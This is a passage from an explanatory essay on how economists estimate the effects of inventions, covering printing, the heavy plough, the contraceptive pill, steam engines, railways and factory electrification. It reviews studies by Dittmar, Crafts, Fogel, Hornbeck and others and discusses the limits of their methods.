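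The simplest comparison, which gives a lead of 0.19, is the most precise and probably the safest. Like the other two methods, it shows that printing cities grew faster, and it does not rely on the claim about Mainz.

### Why the gains stayed local

Books were heavy and easily damaged by damp. In the sixteenth century, insuring and transporting 21 books from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain cost as much as a skilled craftsman earned in 30 days. Printers often found it cheaper to reprint a text locally than to import copies. Printing workshops also brought scholars, merchants and mechanics together, and only people in the same city could take part.

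Dittmar thinks the main benefit was commercial. Printers produced hundreds of arithmetic books and manuals for merchants, beginning with one from Treviso in 1478 meant for young men going into trade. The books taught readers to work out interest, exchange rates and shares of profit, and a manual of 1494 gave the first published account of double-entry bookkeeping. These skills were most useful in places with a lot of trade, and the data fit that idea. Port cities with presses led those without by 1.39 log points, about a fourfold difference in size. Elsewhere the lead was 0.10 log points, not significantly different from zero. Presses seem to have helped cities more where there was a harbour. The fourfold figure rests on only 16 ports with presses and 29 without, so its exact size is unreliable.

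The raw gap in growth also faded. From 1500 to 1800, printing cities grew only 0.07 log points more than the others in total. Adjusted for printers' preference for large cities, which tended to grow slowly, the lead was still 0.30. In Germany and the Netherlands, however, cities with presses did worse than those without, largely because of religious wars. Dittmar linked these wars to the press, since printed propaganda had helped to spread the religious division behind them. Pamphlets may therefore have reduced the wealth that some cities gained from printed arithmetic books.

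### Relative and total effects

A comparison between cities measures a relative effect, how much better one group did than another. The total effect, how much better off everyone was because the invention existed, can be very different. Suppose two towns each have 10,000 people, then one gets a press and 1,000 people move there from the other. The printing town now has 11,000 people and its rival has 9,000, a gap of 2,000, but their combined population has not changed. The gap would also be 2,000 if 2,000 people had moved to the printing town from the countryside, but the number of townspeople would have risen, so the comparison between the two towns cannot distinguish these cases.

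The comparison can also understate the effect of the press. If merchants in the second town bought arithmetic books printed in the first and became better at business, the second town would grow too, and the gap between the towns would be smaller. If the books helped both towns equally, the measured effect would be zero.

To estimate what share of Europe's urban growth came from printing, Dittmar had to assume that presses did not slow growth in cities without them. His lowest estimate is that printing added 0.19 log points of growth to each of the 135 printing cities among the 495 in his main sample. Averaged over all 495, that is about 0.05 log points, which he puts at 18% of the average growth of 0.27. With his estimate based on distance from Mainz, the share rises to 68%. He offers evidence for the assumption, but it is hard to test when cities grew by migration.

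The distinction helps to explain a puzzle that Dittmar starts from. Economists who looked for the effect of printing in the wages and output of whole countries found almost nothing, and Gregory Clark called it "unmeasurably small". Books were a tiny part of the economy, so even a two-thirds fall in their price by 1500 saved people little money. Dittmar argues that the larger benefits came through skills and trade and were concentrated in certain cities. He may be right, but his figures would also fit if printing mostly determined which cities grew. To tell which is true, economists would need to estimate the total effect, as they have tried to do for railways.

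### Printing and the Reformation

Eisenstein had described how printing helped religious dissent. In 2014 Jared Rubin, one of the three economists who wrote about the Ottoman delay, tested the link between printing and religious change. He compared European cities that had at least one press by 1500 with cities that had none, again using distance from Mainz as an instrument. Cities with a press were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600.

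The press was not sufficient to make a place Protestant, nor was it necessary in every city. In Dittmar's data, Italy had more printing cities than any other country, 56 against Germany's 40, and it stayed Catholic. England had three, Denmark two and Sweden one, and all three countries became Protestant, with their kings taking a leading part. Rulers could settle the religion of a whole country, and a preacher could carry a printed argument to a city with no press. Rubin's instrument, distance from Mainz, also has a weakness here that matters less for trade. Mainz lay in the middle of the Holy Roman Empire, whose princes and self-governing cities had unusual freedom to choose a side. Distance from Mainz may partly measure distance from that political system, so the result depends on how well Rubin allowed for each city's political position.

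Later work by Dittmar and Skipper Seabold looked at how many printers competed in a city, rather than whether it had a press. They used book titles from German-speaking cities to measure what printers published. Competition is not random either, so they studied what happened after a printer died, which often gave new firms a chance to enter. Cities with more competition produced more Protestant books and more books teaching business skills. This makes sense because a printer with the only press in town had less reason to risk angering the authorities for a few extra sales. The finding also makes the claim that "printing caused the Reformation" more specific and more conditional, since cities with the same technology produced different books depending on how many printers competed there.

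### The heavy plough on clay soil

White's 1962 book, which contained the stirrup thesis, also made a claim about the heavy plough that has held up better. Farmers around the Mediterranean used the ard, a light plough that scratches the surface and suits dry, sandy soil. White argued that much of northern Europe's best land was heavy clay that the ard could not work properly. The heavy plough has one blade that cuts down into the soil, another that slices under it, and a curved mouldboard that turns the cut earth over. Turning the soil buries weeds and brings up nutrients, and repeated ploughing builds long ridges that let water drain away. White thought the extra food allowed population and towns to grow in the Middle Ages. Rodney Hilton, in his 1963 reply, raised the possibility that population growth had instead led farmers to take up the plough.

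Andersen, Jensen and Skovsgaard (2013), in *The Heavy Plough and the Agricultural Revolution in Medieval Europe*, tested White's claim by comparing regions with different amounts of fertile clay soil. They did not know which farmers owned heavy ploughs, since few mouldboards survive and archaeologists have not been able to date the two from Denmark. Ice and forest formed Europe's clay soils thousands of years before the Middle Ages, so medieval population growth cannot have caused them. If White was right, regions with a lot of fertile clay should have started to pull ahead only once the plough was in wide use.

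That required a date for the heavy plough's wide use. White had inferred from the history of Slavic words for the plough that Slavic peoples already had it by the late sixth century, but Andersen and colleagues thought wide use came much later. The earliest dated examples of the long ridges that only a mouldboard leaves are from around 1000, and English manuscripts show heavy ploughs from the late tenth century. The team took 1000 as the starting point but also estimated the effect century by century, in case that date was wrong. Clay made little consistent difference in the early centuries, and its effect grew from about 900 onwards.

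Across 269 European regions, the plough accounted for 14.3% of the increase in the number of cities between 900 and 1300. Europe went from one city for every 4,900 square kilometres to one for every 3,100. Without the plough, it would have reached an estimated one for every 3,300. The plough also accounted for 7.7% of the rise in population density, but that result is weaker because medieval population figures are partly guesswork and the effect is no longer statistically significant once the calculation allows for similarities between neighbouring regions.

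Denmark offered better data, with 63 medieval towns whose foundation a historian had dated to the nearest 25 years. The clay counties gained more towns, and the 2013 paper attributed 70.6% of Danish urbanisation to the plough. That share dropped in a later version. Skovsgaard (2015), summarising that version under the same title, reported that the plough explained more than 40% of new Danish towns and more than 15% of new European cities between 1000 and 1300. The estimated size of the effect is therefore rough, but its direction has been steadier. *The heavy plow and the agricultural revolution in Medieval Europe* (2016), the version published in a journal, again found that counties and regions with more clay became more urban after about 1000.

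These shares have the same limitation as Dittmar's. Andersen and colleagues estimated what Europe would have looked like without the plough by subtracting the advantage of clay from each region that had it. If people left sandy regions to farm the clay, part of that advantage was a transfer from the sandy regions, and the plough added less to Europe's total than the calculation implies.

One of their tests used the potato, which grows well in many of the same regions but did not reach Europe until after 1492. Land suited to potatoes should therefore not have gained anything between 500 and 1300. It did not, so the result is unlikely to simply reflect good farmland doing well. The test cannot rule out something else that arrived around 1000 and also helped clay regions in particular. Two obvious candidates, both stressed by White himself, are a better horse harness, which let farmers replace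 oxen with faster animals, and the three-field rotation, which left a third of the land unsown each year instead of half. An article on the news site medieval.eu, *The Heavy Plough and the Economic Development AD 900–1300*, announced that the research proved the plough's importance "beyond doubt", but it also quotes a preliminary paper in which Skovsgaard conceded that the results were "silent" on how the new harness and the three-field system affected the plough.

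Andersen and colleagues accept that they measure the effect of a whole package of changes in each region, including whatever the plough brought with it, such as neighbours pooling their oxen because few families could afford a full team. This is reasonable if the other changes followed from the plough. If the harness or crop rotation would have spread anyway, the estimate for the plough includes part of their effect. Archaeologists do not usually try to separate these changes. Hamerow (2023), in *The Medieval Agricultural Revolution*, treats the mouldboard plough and systematic crop rotation together as the key developments that led to open-field farming, in which villagers worked large fields divided into strips. A weaker version of White's claim has survived, that heavy ploughs and whatever came with them helped clay regions to grow. No one has yet tested the stronger claim that the plough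 did this on its own.

### The contraceptive pill and the law

Studies of the contraceptive pill show how researchers can separate two causes that arrived together, if the records are good enough. Women made up 10% of first-year law students in the United States in 1970 and 36% in 1980. Almost half the female college graduates born in 1950 married before they were 23, compared with fewer than 30% of those born in 1957. In *The Power of the Pill*, Goldin and Katz (2002) argued that the pill was an important cause of both changes.

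The pill was approved in 1960, but that date is misleading here because access depended on age and marital status. Married women took it up quickly, and by 1965 it was used by 41% of married women under 30 who used contraception. But until the late 1960s no state let a doctor prescribe it to an unmarried minor without her parents' consent, and in most states she was a minor until 21. States then began to lower the age of majority or let "mature minors" decide for themselves, and by 1972 most had lowered the age to 18. Among female graduates, the share who first took the pill between 18 and 20 rose from about 10% of those born in 1945 to 30% of those born in 1950. These figures rely on women's memories in a 1987 survey, so Goldin and Katz checked them against a 1971 survey. The share of young women who had used the pill before turning 20 was 33% in one survey and 34% in the other.

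Because states changed their laws in different years, Goldin and Katz could compare women of the same age in states with and without legal access to the pill. They proposed that the pill had two effects. A woman starting long professional training no longer had to choose between abstinence and a serious risk of pregnancy. And once other couples were also postponing marriage, a woman who waited until after law school had more unmarried men to choose from. In *More Power to the Pill*, Bailey used the same differences in state law and found that access before 21 made a first birth before 22 less likely and increased women's paid work.

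Young women gained access to the pill at about the same time as abortion became legal. Some states legalised abortion around 1970, and the Supreme Court extended legal abortion to the whole country in 1973. A law that lowered the age of majority could also let an 18-year-old consent to either. Goldin and Katz had considered abortion as an alternative explanation, but the economist Caitlin Myers argued in *Power of the pill or power of abortion?* (2012) that existing research had not accounted for it adequately and had classified state laws inconsistently. Using a new record of each state's policies on both, she found that access to the pill had little effect on whether women married or became mothers young. Legal abortion, and laws that let young unmarried women consent to it, substantially delayed marriage and motherhood.

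Myers (2017) reached the same conclusion in the published version of *The Power of Abortion Policy*, which appeared in the same journal as Goldin and Katz's article. She still thought the pill had contributed to the change in sexual behaviour. Her result does not directly settle whether the pill helped women enter law and medicine, but it weakens the case for one of the routes Goldin and Katz proposed, that the pill helped women's careers by delaying marriage.

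All of these are also relative effects, between states. Women from different states competed for the same law school places, so some who gained a place because of early access may have taken it from women elsewhere, which would make the comparison overstate the pill's total effect. The comparison would understate the effect if women in states with strict laws also married later because marrying later had become normal across the country.

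Myers could revise the earlier findings because the dates of each state's laws on contraception and abortion are known, and the two kinds of law did not always change at the same time. Historians have no comparable dates for the harness and the plough. Until somebody can show that farmers in some clay counties had one long before the other, economists can measure what changed after about 1000 but not how much each invention contributed.

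## Growth accounting and counterfactual calculation: steam engines and railways

Economists have tried to calculate directly how much steam engines and railways added to the whole economy, because nineteenth-century figures for horsepower, freight, prices and national income survive. Comparing cities with and without presses cannot show how much printing added to Europe as a whole.

The older view they were testing held that industrial growth began suddenly and that steam started it. In *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960), the American economist W. W. Rostow argued that a country passes through a short "take-off", after which growth sustains itself. (AI forecasters use the word in a different sense.) He called the railway "the most powerful single initiator of take-offs" because it cut transport costs, created an export industry and led to modern coal, iron and engineering industries (quoted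 in Mitchell 1964, *The Coming of the Railway and United Kingdom Economic Growth*). Rostow did not give railways this role in Britain, whose take-off he dated to the end of the eighteenth century. Other historians gave that role to the stationary steam engine. The economic historian Arnold Toynbee wrote in 1884 that the power-loom and the steam engine had "shattered" the old system of making goods at home, and Ashton's remark about the "pivot" belongs to the same tradition.

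Early national figures seemed to show a sudden jump in the growth of total factor productivity, which is the output growth left over after counting growth in labour and capital. Charles Feinstein's 1981 estimates put it at 0.2% a year before 1800 and 1.3% in 1800–30. Later work, much of it by Crafts and Knick Harley, removed the jump. Crafts estimated 0.3% a year in 1780–1831 and 0.75% in 1831–73. These revisions left less growth for steam to explain, but did not show how much of the remainder came from steam.

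### Dividing growth into shares

Growth accounting starts from an equation for national output:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and A is total factor productivity. If markets are competitive, α equals the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital. Crafts uses 0.4 for Britain, which leaves 0.6 for labour. In terms of growth rates, the equation becomes:

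growth of A = growth of Y − (0.4 × growth of K) − (0.6 × growth of L)

Between 1780 and 1831, British output grew 1.7% a year. Growth in capital accounted for 0.6 percentage points of that and growth in labour for 0.8, which leaves 0.3 for total factor productivity (A). Nobody observes A directly, so it includes any errors in the other figures as well as gains from better machines and organisation.

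Crafts counted two contributions from steam to growth in output per worker. The first came from giving each worker more steam power. Between 1870 and 1910, steam horsepower per worker grew 3.9% a year, and the owners of engines received about 2.2% of national income. Multiplying these figures gives a contribution of about 0.09% a year. The second came from engines becoming cheaper to buy and run, which Crafts estimated by calculating a social saving.

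### A worked social saving

A social saving is the extra resources an economy would have spent to get the same service from the older technology. For a railway that replaced a canal, Crafts (2002), in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*, writes it as:

social saving = (price by water − price by rail) × quantity carried by rail

Crafts estimated the saving from better steam engines between 1870 and 1910 by comparing the cost of power from older and newer engines. In a typical Lancashire textile mill, one horsepower for a year cost £7.9 in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910, in 1900 prices, including coal, labour, interest and wear. Britain had 9.659 million steam horsepower at the end of the period, so a saving of £3.9 per horsepower came to about £37.7 million, or 1.84% of national output. Over forty years, that is about 0.05% a year.

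The result depends heavily on which year's horsepower is used. Multiplying £3.9 per horsepower by the 1.668 million horsepower in use in 1870 would give only £6.5 million. Mill owners facing the 1870 cost in 1910 would have installed fewer engines, so £37.7 million overstates what cheaper power was worth to them. Economists therefore usually present a social saving as an upper limit.

Stationary engines contributed 0.14% a year in 1870–1910 (0.05 plus 0.09). Crafts did the same calculation for other periods and for railways. In his 2003 working paper, stationary engines and railways together contributed 0.01% a year to growth in output per worker in 1760–1800, 0.02% in 1800–30, 0.20% in 1830–50, 0.38% in 1850–70 and 0.21% in 1870–1910. His 2004 article added steamships, which raised the last two figures.

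| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total, 2003 paper | Steamships | Total, 2004 article |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | – | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

*Contributions to growth in British output per worker, in % a year (Crafts).*

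Crafts's national figures imply that output per worker grew roughly 0.4% a year in 1780–1831 and a little over 1.1% in 1831–73. Steam therefore supplied about a twentieth of the growth during the classic Industrial Revolution and about a third in 1850–70. Crafts concludes that an account of the century's growth that rests mainly on steam is "surely misconceived". That is fair for the decades Rostow had in mind, but a third is still a lot for one technology. Until 1870, most of steam's contribution came from railways, not from the mill and mine engines that Ashton described.

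A lower estimate of steam's contribution to growth does not lower the estimate for invention in general. In his 2002 paper, Crafts attributed 0.68 percentage points of the 0.78% annual growth in output per worker between 1780 and 1860 to technological change of all kinds. Cotton, wool, iron, canals, ships and railways together accounted for 0.46 points, and many of the machines in those industries first ran on water or muscle power.

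### Why steam was late

In 1800, three decades after Watt's patent, Britain had 120,000 horsepower of water power and only 35,000 of steam. Steam caught up only in 1830, when each supplied about 160,000 horsepower and steam engines made up around 1.5% of the country's capital.

The delay was mostly due to running costs. Watt's engines worked at low pressure and burned about 12.5 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour. The earlier Newcomen engines had burned 30 pounds, but a mill with a good stream needed no fuel. The yearly cost of a steam horsepower was £20.4 in both 1800 and 1830. Higher pressure eventually reduced coal use to about 5 pounds, but it needed boilers that could safely contain the steam.

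Engineers in Cornwall built high-pressure engines early in the nineteenth century because coal there was very expensive and the tin mines needed pumping. Nuvolari and Verspagen (2009), in *Technical choice, innovation, and British steam engineering, 1800–50*, note that people immediately and widely discussed the fuel savings, yet the engines did not spread. Lancashire mill owners had cheap coal and needed steady power, so the savings did not justify the extra fixed costs. In the early 1840s, the Lancashire boiler made high pressure profitable in textile mills. After 1850, physicists' new theory of heat explained why high pressure saved fuel, and engineers worked much harder on high-pressure engines. By 1870, steam power cost £8.0 per horsepower per year.

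Crafts puts the lag between Watt's engine and the peak at about 80 years in the text of both versions, but at about a hundred years in the abstract of the 2004 article. The best two decades ran from 1850 to 1870, so they began roughly 80 years after the engine and ended roughly a hundred years after it. Eighty is the better figure for the delay, and Crafts compares it with the 40 years that electricity took in the United States.

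Nick von Tunzelmann had found a similarly small effect in *Steam Power and British Industrialization to 1860* (1978). He estimated that replacing every stationary steam engine in Britain in 1800 would have cost about 0.2% of national income, and that losing only Watt's improvements would have cost about 0.1%. Bruland and Smith argue in *Assessing the role of steam power in the first industrial revolution* (2013) that the finding also matters because it challenges a dominant way of writing the history of technology.

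### What the accounts leave out

Crafts's method omits spillovers, the gains that an invention brings to people who neither make nor own it. A standard example is the gain to factory owners who redesigned their buildings around electric motors. Crafts thinks steam's spillovers were negligible before 1850, because Manchester and Birmingham had already grown up on canals and inventors had developed the main textile machines for other kinds of power. After 1850 the spillovers may have been much larger, since better engines let manufacturers concentrate in cities. Including them would probably raise steam's total contribution to growth but make its effect look even later.

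Crafts also warned that the accounts do not show how much slower growth would have been without steam. The economist Robert Fogel partly addressed this problem by counting only the improvement in technique and leaving out the capital, which could have earned a normal return elsewhere. Applying that rule to Crafts's figures cuts steam's contribution in 1830–50 from 0.20% to 0.04% a year, because most of it came from investment in railways. In 1850–70 it falls from 0.41% to 0.21%. Crafts expected many economists to choose something between the two methods, since investors might not have found enough other projects that paid as well.

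The horsepower figures are also in doubt. Much of the evidence comes from the Factory Returns, reports by inspectors whose main job was to enforce laws protecting women and children at work. Before 1860 the returns covered only textile mills, and even the much broader return of 1870 omitted flour mills, mines and waterworks. Bottomley (2024), in *Stationary steam power in the United Kingdom, 1800–70*, made a count for one county, Suffolk, from engine makers' registers, newspapers, tax records and trade directories. He found about 3,640 horsepower in use in 1870 in the industries the inspectors should have covered, compared with the 1,792 they reported. He found about 1,540 more in other sectors.

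Bottomley then assumed that inspectors elsewhere had missed engines at the same rate, and estimated that the United Kingdom had 3.3 million steam horsepower in 1870, about 60% more than the standard estimate. For manufacturing he estimates 2.48 million against the standard 1.4 million, about three-quarters more, and because he counted cautiously he thinks the true figure was at least double the standard one. Suffolk is a small base for this extrapolation, since its factories had less than 0.2% of the steam power in the national return. Inspectors may also have found it easier to count the engines of a large Lancashire mill than those of a country brewery. Bottomley replies that Suffolk's inspector was unusually diligent and that most other counties did not even file a complete return.

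Bottomley's revision would change Crafts's numbers less than it first appears. Crafts put the engines in use in 1870 at 1.67 million horsepower, and Bottomley's equivalent figure is 2.44 million. If steam's share of income and its cost savings rose in proportion, the contribution of stationary engines to growth in 1850–70 would rise from 0.12% to about 0.18% a year. The estimates for the early decades would change little. Bottomley could document only 16 engines in Suffolk in 1837, and he accepts that wide use in 1850 and 1870 does not make steam a cause of an Industrial Revolution usually dated to 1760–1830. But after 1837, steam power in Suffolk doubled every six or seven years as cheaper shipping lowered the price of coal, and this happened before most industries had adopted high-pressure engines. High pressure may therefore explain less of the delay in steam's effect on growth than Crafts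 thought, at least in places far from a coalfield.

Bottomley's stronger objection is that a social saving assumes the older technology could have done the same work at some price, and for some work it could not. From 1875 London pumped its sewage with steam engines producing 2,528 horsepower. A good waterwheel produced about 40, so the city would have needed more than sixty, and its small tributary rivers probably had no site for even one. In 1858 advisers told the market town of Bury St Edmunds that its river did not fall far enough to raise the town's water, so it bought an engine of about 8 horsepower. These cases show that steam was necessary for particular tasks in particular places, including sanitation that saved many lives. Without steam, Britain might have had smaller towns and more factories in the hills, and a comparison of prices per horsepower leaves out the resulting losses.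 Formal models of AI research also depend on how far one input can replace another.

### Fogel's railways

Fogel had applied the social saving to American railways in *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964). Many historians had assumed that the United States could not have grown as it did without railways. Fogel imagined the country moving its farm products in 1890 with only rivers, canals and wagons.

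The rates he used explain most of the result. Carrying a ton one mile cost 0.63 cents by rail, 0.49 cents by river and 23.1 cents by wagon. Water was slightly cheaper than rail, so the real expense in a country without railways was getting crops to the water. Donaldson and Hornbeck (2013), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, summarise how Fogel added it up:

- For trade from the Midwest to the East and South, the extra cost was at most $73 million a year, or 0.6% of national product.
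- Farms within 40 miles of a navigable waterway would have paid up to $94 million more to reach their local markets.
- Fogel assumed that land farther from water would go out of farming, and counted all of its rent, $154 million, as lost.

The total was $321 million, or 2.7% of national product. Fogel thought new canals could have recovered about 30% of the local losses. He concluded that "no single innovation was vital for economic growth during the nineteenth century".

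Economists have usually considered Fogel's figure of 2.7% small, but it is about half the rent on all American farmland, which came to 5.35% of national product. Because that rent was so low, his method could not have produced a very large figure for agriculture. G. R. Hawke later made a similar calculation for England and Wales in 1850 and found a saving of £9.7 million, about 1.9% of British output of £523 million.

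### Railways in every county

Donaldson and Hornbeck wanted to estimate the effect of railways from what happened to American counties as the network grew. Comparing counties with and without railways would have measured only a relative effect, as Dittmar's comparison did for printing cities. A new line also affects counties it never enters, because their farmers gain customers or competitors, and by 1890 hardly any farmland was out of reach of a railway.

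Their solution was to calculate each county's "market access", roughly how many people it could trade with cheaply:

market access of a county = the sum, over all other counties, of population × (cost of trade)^(−θ)

θ determines how quickly trade falls as trade costs rise. A distant railway can change a county's market access, so the measure includes indirect effects that a simple comparison misses. Donaldson and Hornbeck mapped railways, waterways and wagon routes and calculated the cheapest route between every pair of counties in 1870 and 1890. They compared changes in market access with changes in the value of farmland. Land cannot move, so its value should rise when its crops become easier to sell.

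A 10% rise in market access raised land values by about 11%. Railway companies may have built lines where farming was already improving, so Donaldson and Hornbeck also tried controlling for track within the county and using only access to distant markets. The result largely held. They then recalculated market access for 1890 with every railway removed. Farmland would have lost 63.5% of its value, an annual loss equal to 3.4% of national product. In the 2016 published version, the figures were 60% and 3.2%. Fogel's proposed canals would have recovered only 13% of the loss, because railways reached far more places than canals could.

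This was only slightly above Fogel's 2.7%, but Fogel had presented his figure as an upper limit.

### Firms that were too small

Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, obtained a far larger estimate by dropping the earlier calculations' assumption that the economy was perfectly efficient. In a perfectly efficient economy, firms expand until the last dollar they spend on labour and materials brings in exactly one dollar. If a railway leads a workshop to grow a little, the extra output is worth no more than it cost, so the only gain is cheaper transport. But manufacturers in the censuses of 1860, 1870 and 1880 spent on average only about 80 cents on inputs for every dollar of revenue. Some could not borrow enough to expand, and others kept output low and prices high. If such a workshop spends another $80 and produces another $100 of goods, the country is $20 better off, even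 if its machines are no better.

Hornbeck and Rotemberg found that railways caused many workshops of this kind to expand. Between 1860 and 1880, productivity, which they define as the value of output minus the cost of inputs, grew 20% more in counties whose market access rose by one standard deviation more than others'. Almost all the gain came from using more labour and materials in places that had been using too little, not from firms getting better at turning inputs into goods.

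They then used a model of trade between counties to estimate the loss if the United States had had no railways in 1890. The size of that loss depends on how many people would still have lived in the country.

| Assumption about 1890 without railways | Loss of national productivity |
|---|---|
| Same population | 5.5% |
| Population 33% lower | 14% |
| Population 51% lower | 20% |
| Population 66% lower | 26.7% |
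| Population free to fall, firms held back only in manufacturing | 16.5% |
| No firms held back | 0% |

These losses are in addition to the direct transport costs that Fogel measured. Even with the same population, the total would be 8.2% (5.5% plus Fogel's 2.7%), about three times his figure. Fogel's canals would have helped little, since the loss would still be 23.5% with them in place.

Hornbeck and Rotemberg disagree with Fogel about what happens when people adapt to the absence of railways. Fogel assumed that Americans would ship the same goods at higher cost, and he called the extra cost the social saving of railways. Americans could have done better by shipping less, so he thought the true loss must be smaller than this figure. Hornbeck and Rotemberg reply that shipping less also means producing less, which adds to the loss if that production was worth more than it cost. Their argument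 is sound wherever firms are kept from producing as much as would be worthwhile, and in such an economy the social saving is not an upper limit on the loss.

The 26.7% estimate is much less secure than the argument behind it. Hornbeck and Rotemberg give a 99% range of 24.7% to 26.9%, but that range reflects only uncertainty in measuring how far firms were held back. Their estimate varies from 5.5% to 26.7% depending on what they assume about population. For the highest figure, they assume that without railways, workers would have left or stayed away until those who remained were as well off as with railways, which would have made the population two-thirds smaller. Many of those workers would have lived in Europe instead, and the calculation leaves out what they would have produced there. As with printing, part of one country's gain may be another's loss. But the lowest figure, which assumes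 an unchanged population, leaves out a fall of about a third in workers' living standards.

Hornbeck (2025), in *Amplified Gains from Transportation Infrastructure Investments*, a lecture at Northwestern University, gives successive estimates of the railways' effect of 2.7% based on transport costs, 3.2% based on the value of farmland and 27% based on the surplus from all production. Fogel measured a narrower effect and wrongly thought it set an upper limit on the total. Because the estimates measure different things, the tenfold rise does not mean that he made a tenfold error.

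Crafts's accounts for steam also assume competitive markets, so they may also understate its contribution. If British firms were held back as American ones were, cheaper power would have let them expand and produced gains that the accounts leave out. This would matter most after the 1840s, when the cost of a steam horsepower was falling quickly. It could add little before 1830, because steam power was no cheaper in 1830 than in 1800 and most firms had no new reason to expand.

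## Records of factories and workshops: what machines needed around them

National figures combine all workshops, so if output per worker rises after a new source of power arrives, they cannot show whether the gain came from the power, from rearranged buildings or from the closure of badly run firms. Historians can sometimes separate these causes using records of individual factories, which list machines, workers and output. Such records survive unevenly, but they show what else had to change, who changed it and how long that took.

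### From one steam engine to a motor on each machine

Most nineteenth-century factories ran on a single steam engine or water wheel. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes how the engine or wheel turned steel or iron "line shafts" that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Leather belts ran from these to shorter shafts and then down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the line shafts. Other belts passed between floors through holes that could let a fire spread. The shafts and belts ran all day, however few machines were working. Turning the shafting alone took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power, and if the engine broke down, the factory could stop.

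American factories began using electric motors in 1883. At first, owners replaced the engine with a motor and kept everything else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. Other firms adopted group drive, in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. General Electric's works at Schenectady used 43 motors to turn about a mile of shafting. The shafts disappeared only with unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor.

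Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of production costs, so this saved less than 1% of total cost. Rearranging the factory mattered more. Once machines no longer had to line up with shafts, owners could place them in the order in which the work passed through them, and workers spent less time carrying materials. Overhead cranes could reach any part of the floor. The US Government Printing Office added forty presses without enlarging its building.

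In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor of electrical engineering, reported that factories with electric drive often produced 20 to 30% more with the same floor space, machines and workers. He and many of Devine's other witnesses were engineers speaking at technical meetings, and some worked for firms that sold motors, so they probably heard more about successes than failures. But customers agreed with them on the main point. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power as the old system.

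Several groups had to act before most factories could use unit drive. It needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load. Toolmakers had to redesign machines they had always built for belts, and by 1904 several of the largest makers of lathes had adapted only 30% of their models. Electricity companies had to build large power stations and long transmission lines. Factories bought the electricity for 36% of their motor capacity in 1909 and 57% in 1919. Owners also had to be willing to scrap equipment that still worked, and few were. One shoe factory in Maine was still turning line shafts with electric motors in 1962.

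Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove American factory machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929. Nobody counted how many factories used unit drive, so Devine infers from engineers' debates, the design of machine tools and the growth of the electricity companies that it came into wide use in the 1920s.

### David's dynamo argument

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". The economic historian Paul David replied in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that the dynamo, the machine that generates electricity, had also been slow to raise productivity. Factories had motors in the 1880s, but the large gains came only in the 1920s, when owners built new plants around the motors.

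David and Wright (2003) measure the delay in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*. For about three decades, American manufacturing output grew less than 1% a year faster than the capital and labour used to produce it, but between 1919 and 1929 it grew more than 5% a year faster. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause. Electricity had become much cheaper after about 1914, and good conditions for investment in the 1920s led firms to build new single-storey factories with unit drive.

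David and Wright credit electricity with only part of the growth in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s, and they also point to changes in the labor market. More than a million Europeans a year moved to the United States before 1914, but the war and then new laws stopped most of this immigration. Adjusted for inflation, hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. Employers hired more carefully and kept workers longer. In growth accounting exercises, electrification accounts for between a quarter and half of the growth in manufacturing productivity in 1919–29.

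How much electric power raised productivity depended on local conditions. By the end of the 1930s, British factories used electric power about as widely as American ones. Yet total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew only 1.9% a year in 1924–37, up from 0.6% before the First World War. In Japan the rate rose from 2.2% a year in 1908–20 to 4.3% in the 1920s, and by 1930 Japanese factories had moved to electricity more completely than American ones. Many small Japanese weaving workshops had never owned a steam engine, so they had no shafts to replace, and a small motor let them go straight from hand looms to power looms. The Japanese could also borrow methods that Americans had spent decades working out. The forty-year delay therefore came partly from going first and having a lot of old equipment.

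### Mill by mill in North Carolina

Devine and David had to rely on engineers' accounts and industry totals, because the US Census's records of individual factories from this period no longer exist. Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, instead used reports by North Carolina's labour department, which covered 714 cotton mills between 1905 and 1926. The share of mills using electricity rose from 5% to 83%. Because the mills switched in different years, Damron could compare those that had just switched with those that had not.

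Output per worker rose by about 10% in mills that adopted electricity. These mills also installed more power and more spindles per worker, but this explained little of the gain, since total factor productivity rose by about 9%. Damron concludes by elimination that the rest came from reorganising the mill, an inference with the same weakness as White's argument about the stirrup.

A second, more direct comparison is consistent with the idea that the old shafts and belts limited the gains from electricity. All-electric mills produced about 11% more per worker than mills with no electricity. Mills that combined electricity with steam or water produced only about 1% more, which is not distinguishable from zero. But this compares different mills, not the same mills before and after electrification. New mills mostly opened with electricity, so the all-electric group probably included many with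 newer machines or better sites.

Damron also tested two benefits that earlier writers had credited to electricity. Mills that adopted it were no more likely to run a night shift, and they did not make noticeably more valuable goods from each pound of cotton.

The records also suggest why some mills were slow to adopt electricity. Among factories outside the textile industry, those within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to use electricity, but those between 30 and 70 kilometres away were no more likely to use it than those farther off. Companies were more likely to use electricity than individual owners, mainly because they had more capital. Nineteen of the 136 cotton mills that opened after 1919 did not use electricity. Three of these had taken over an old factory, and five were in towns where no other mill had electricity.

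### Learning to run a cotton mill

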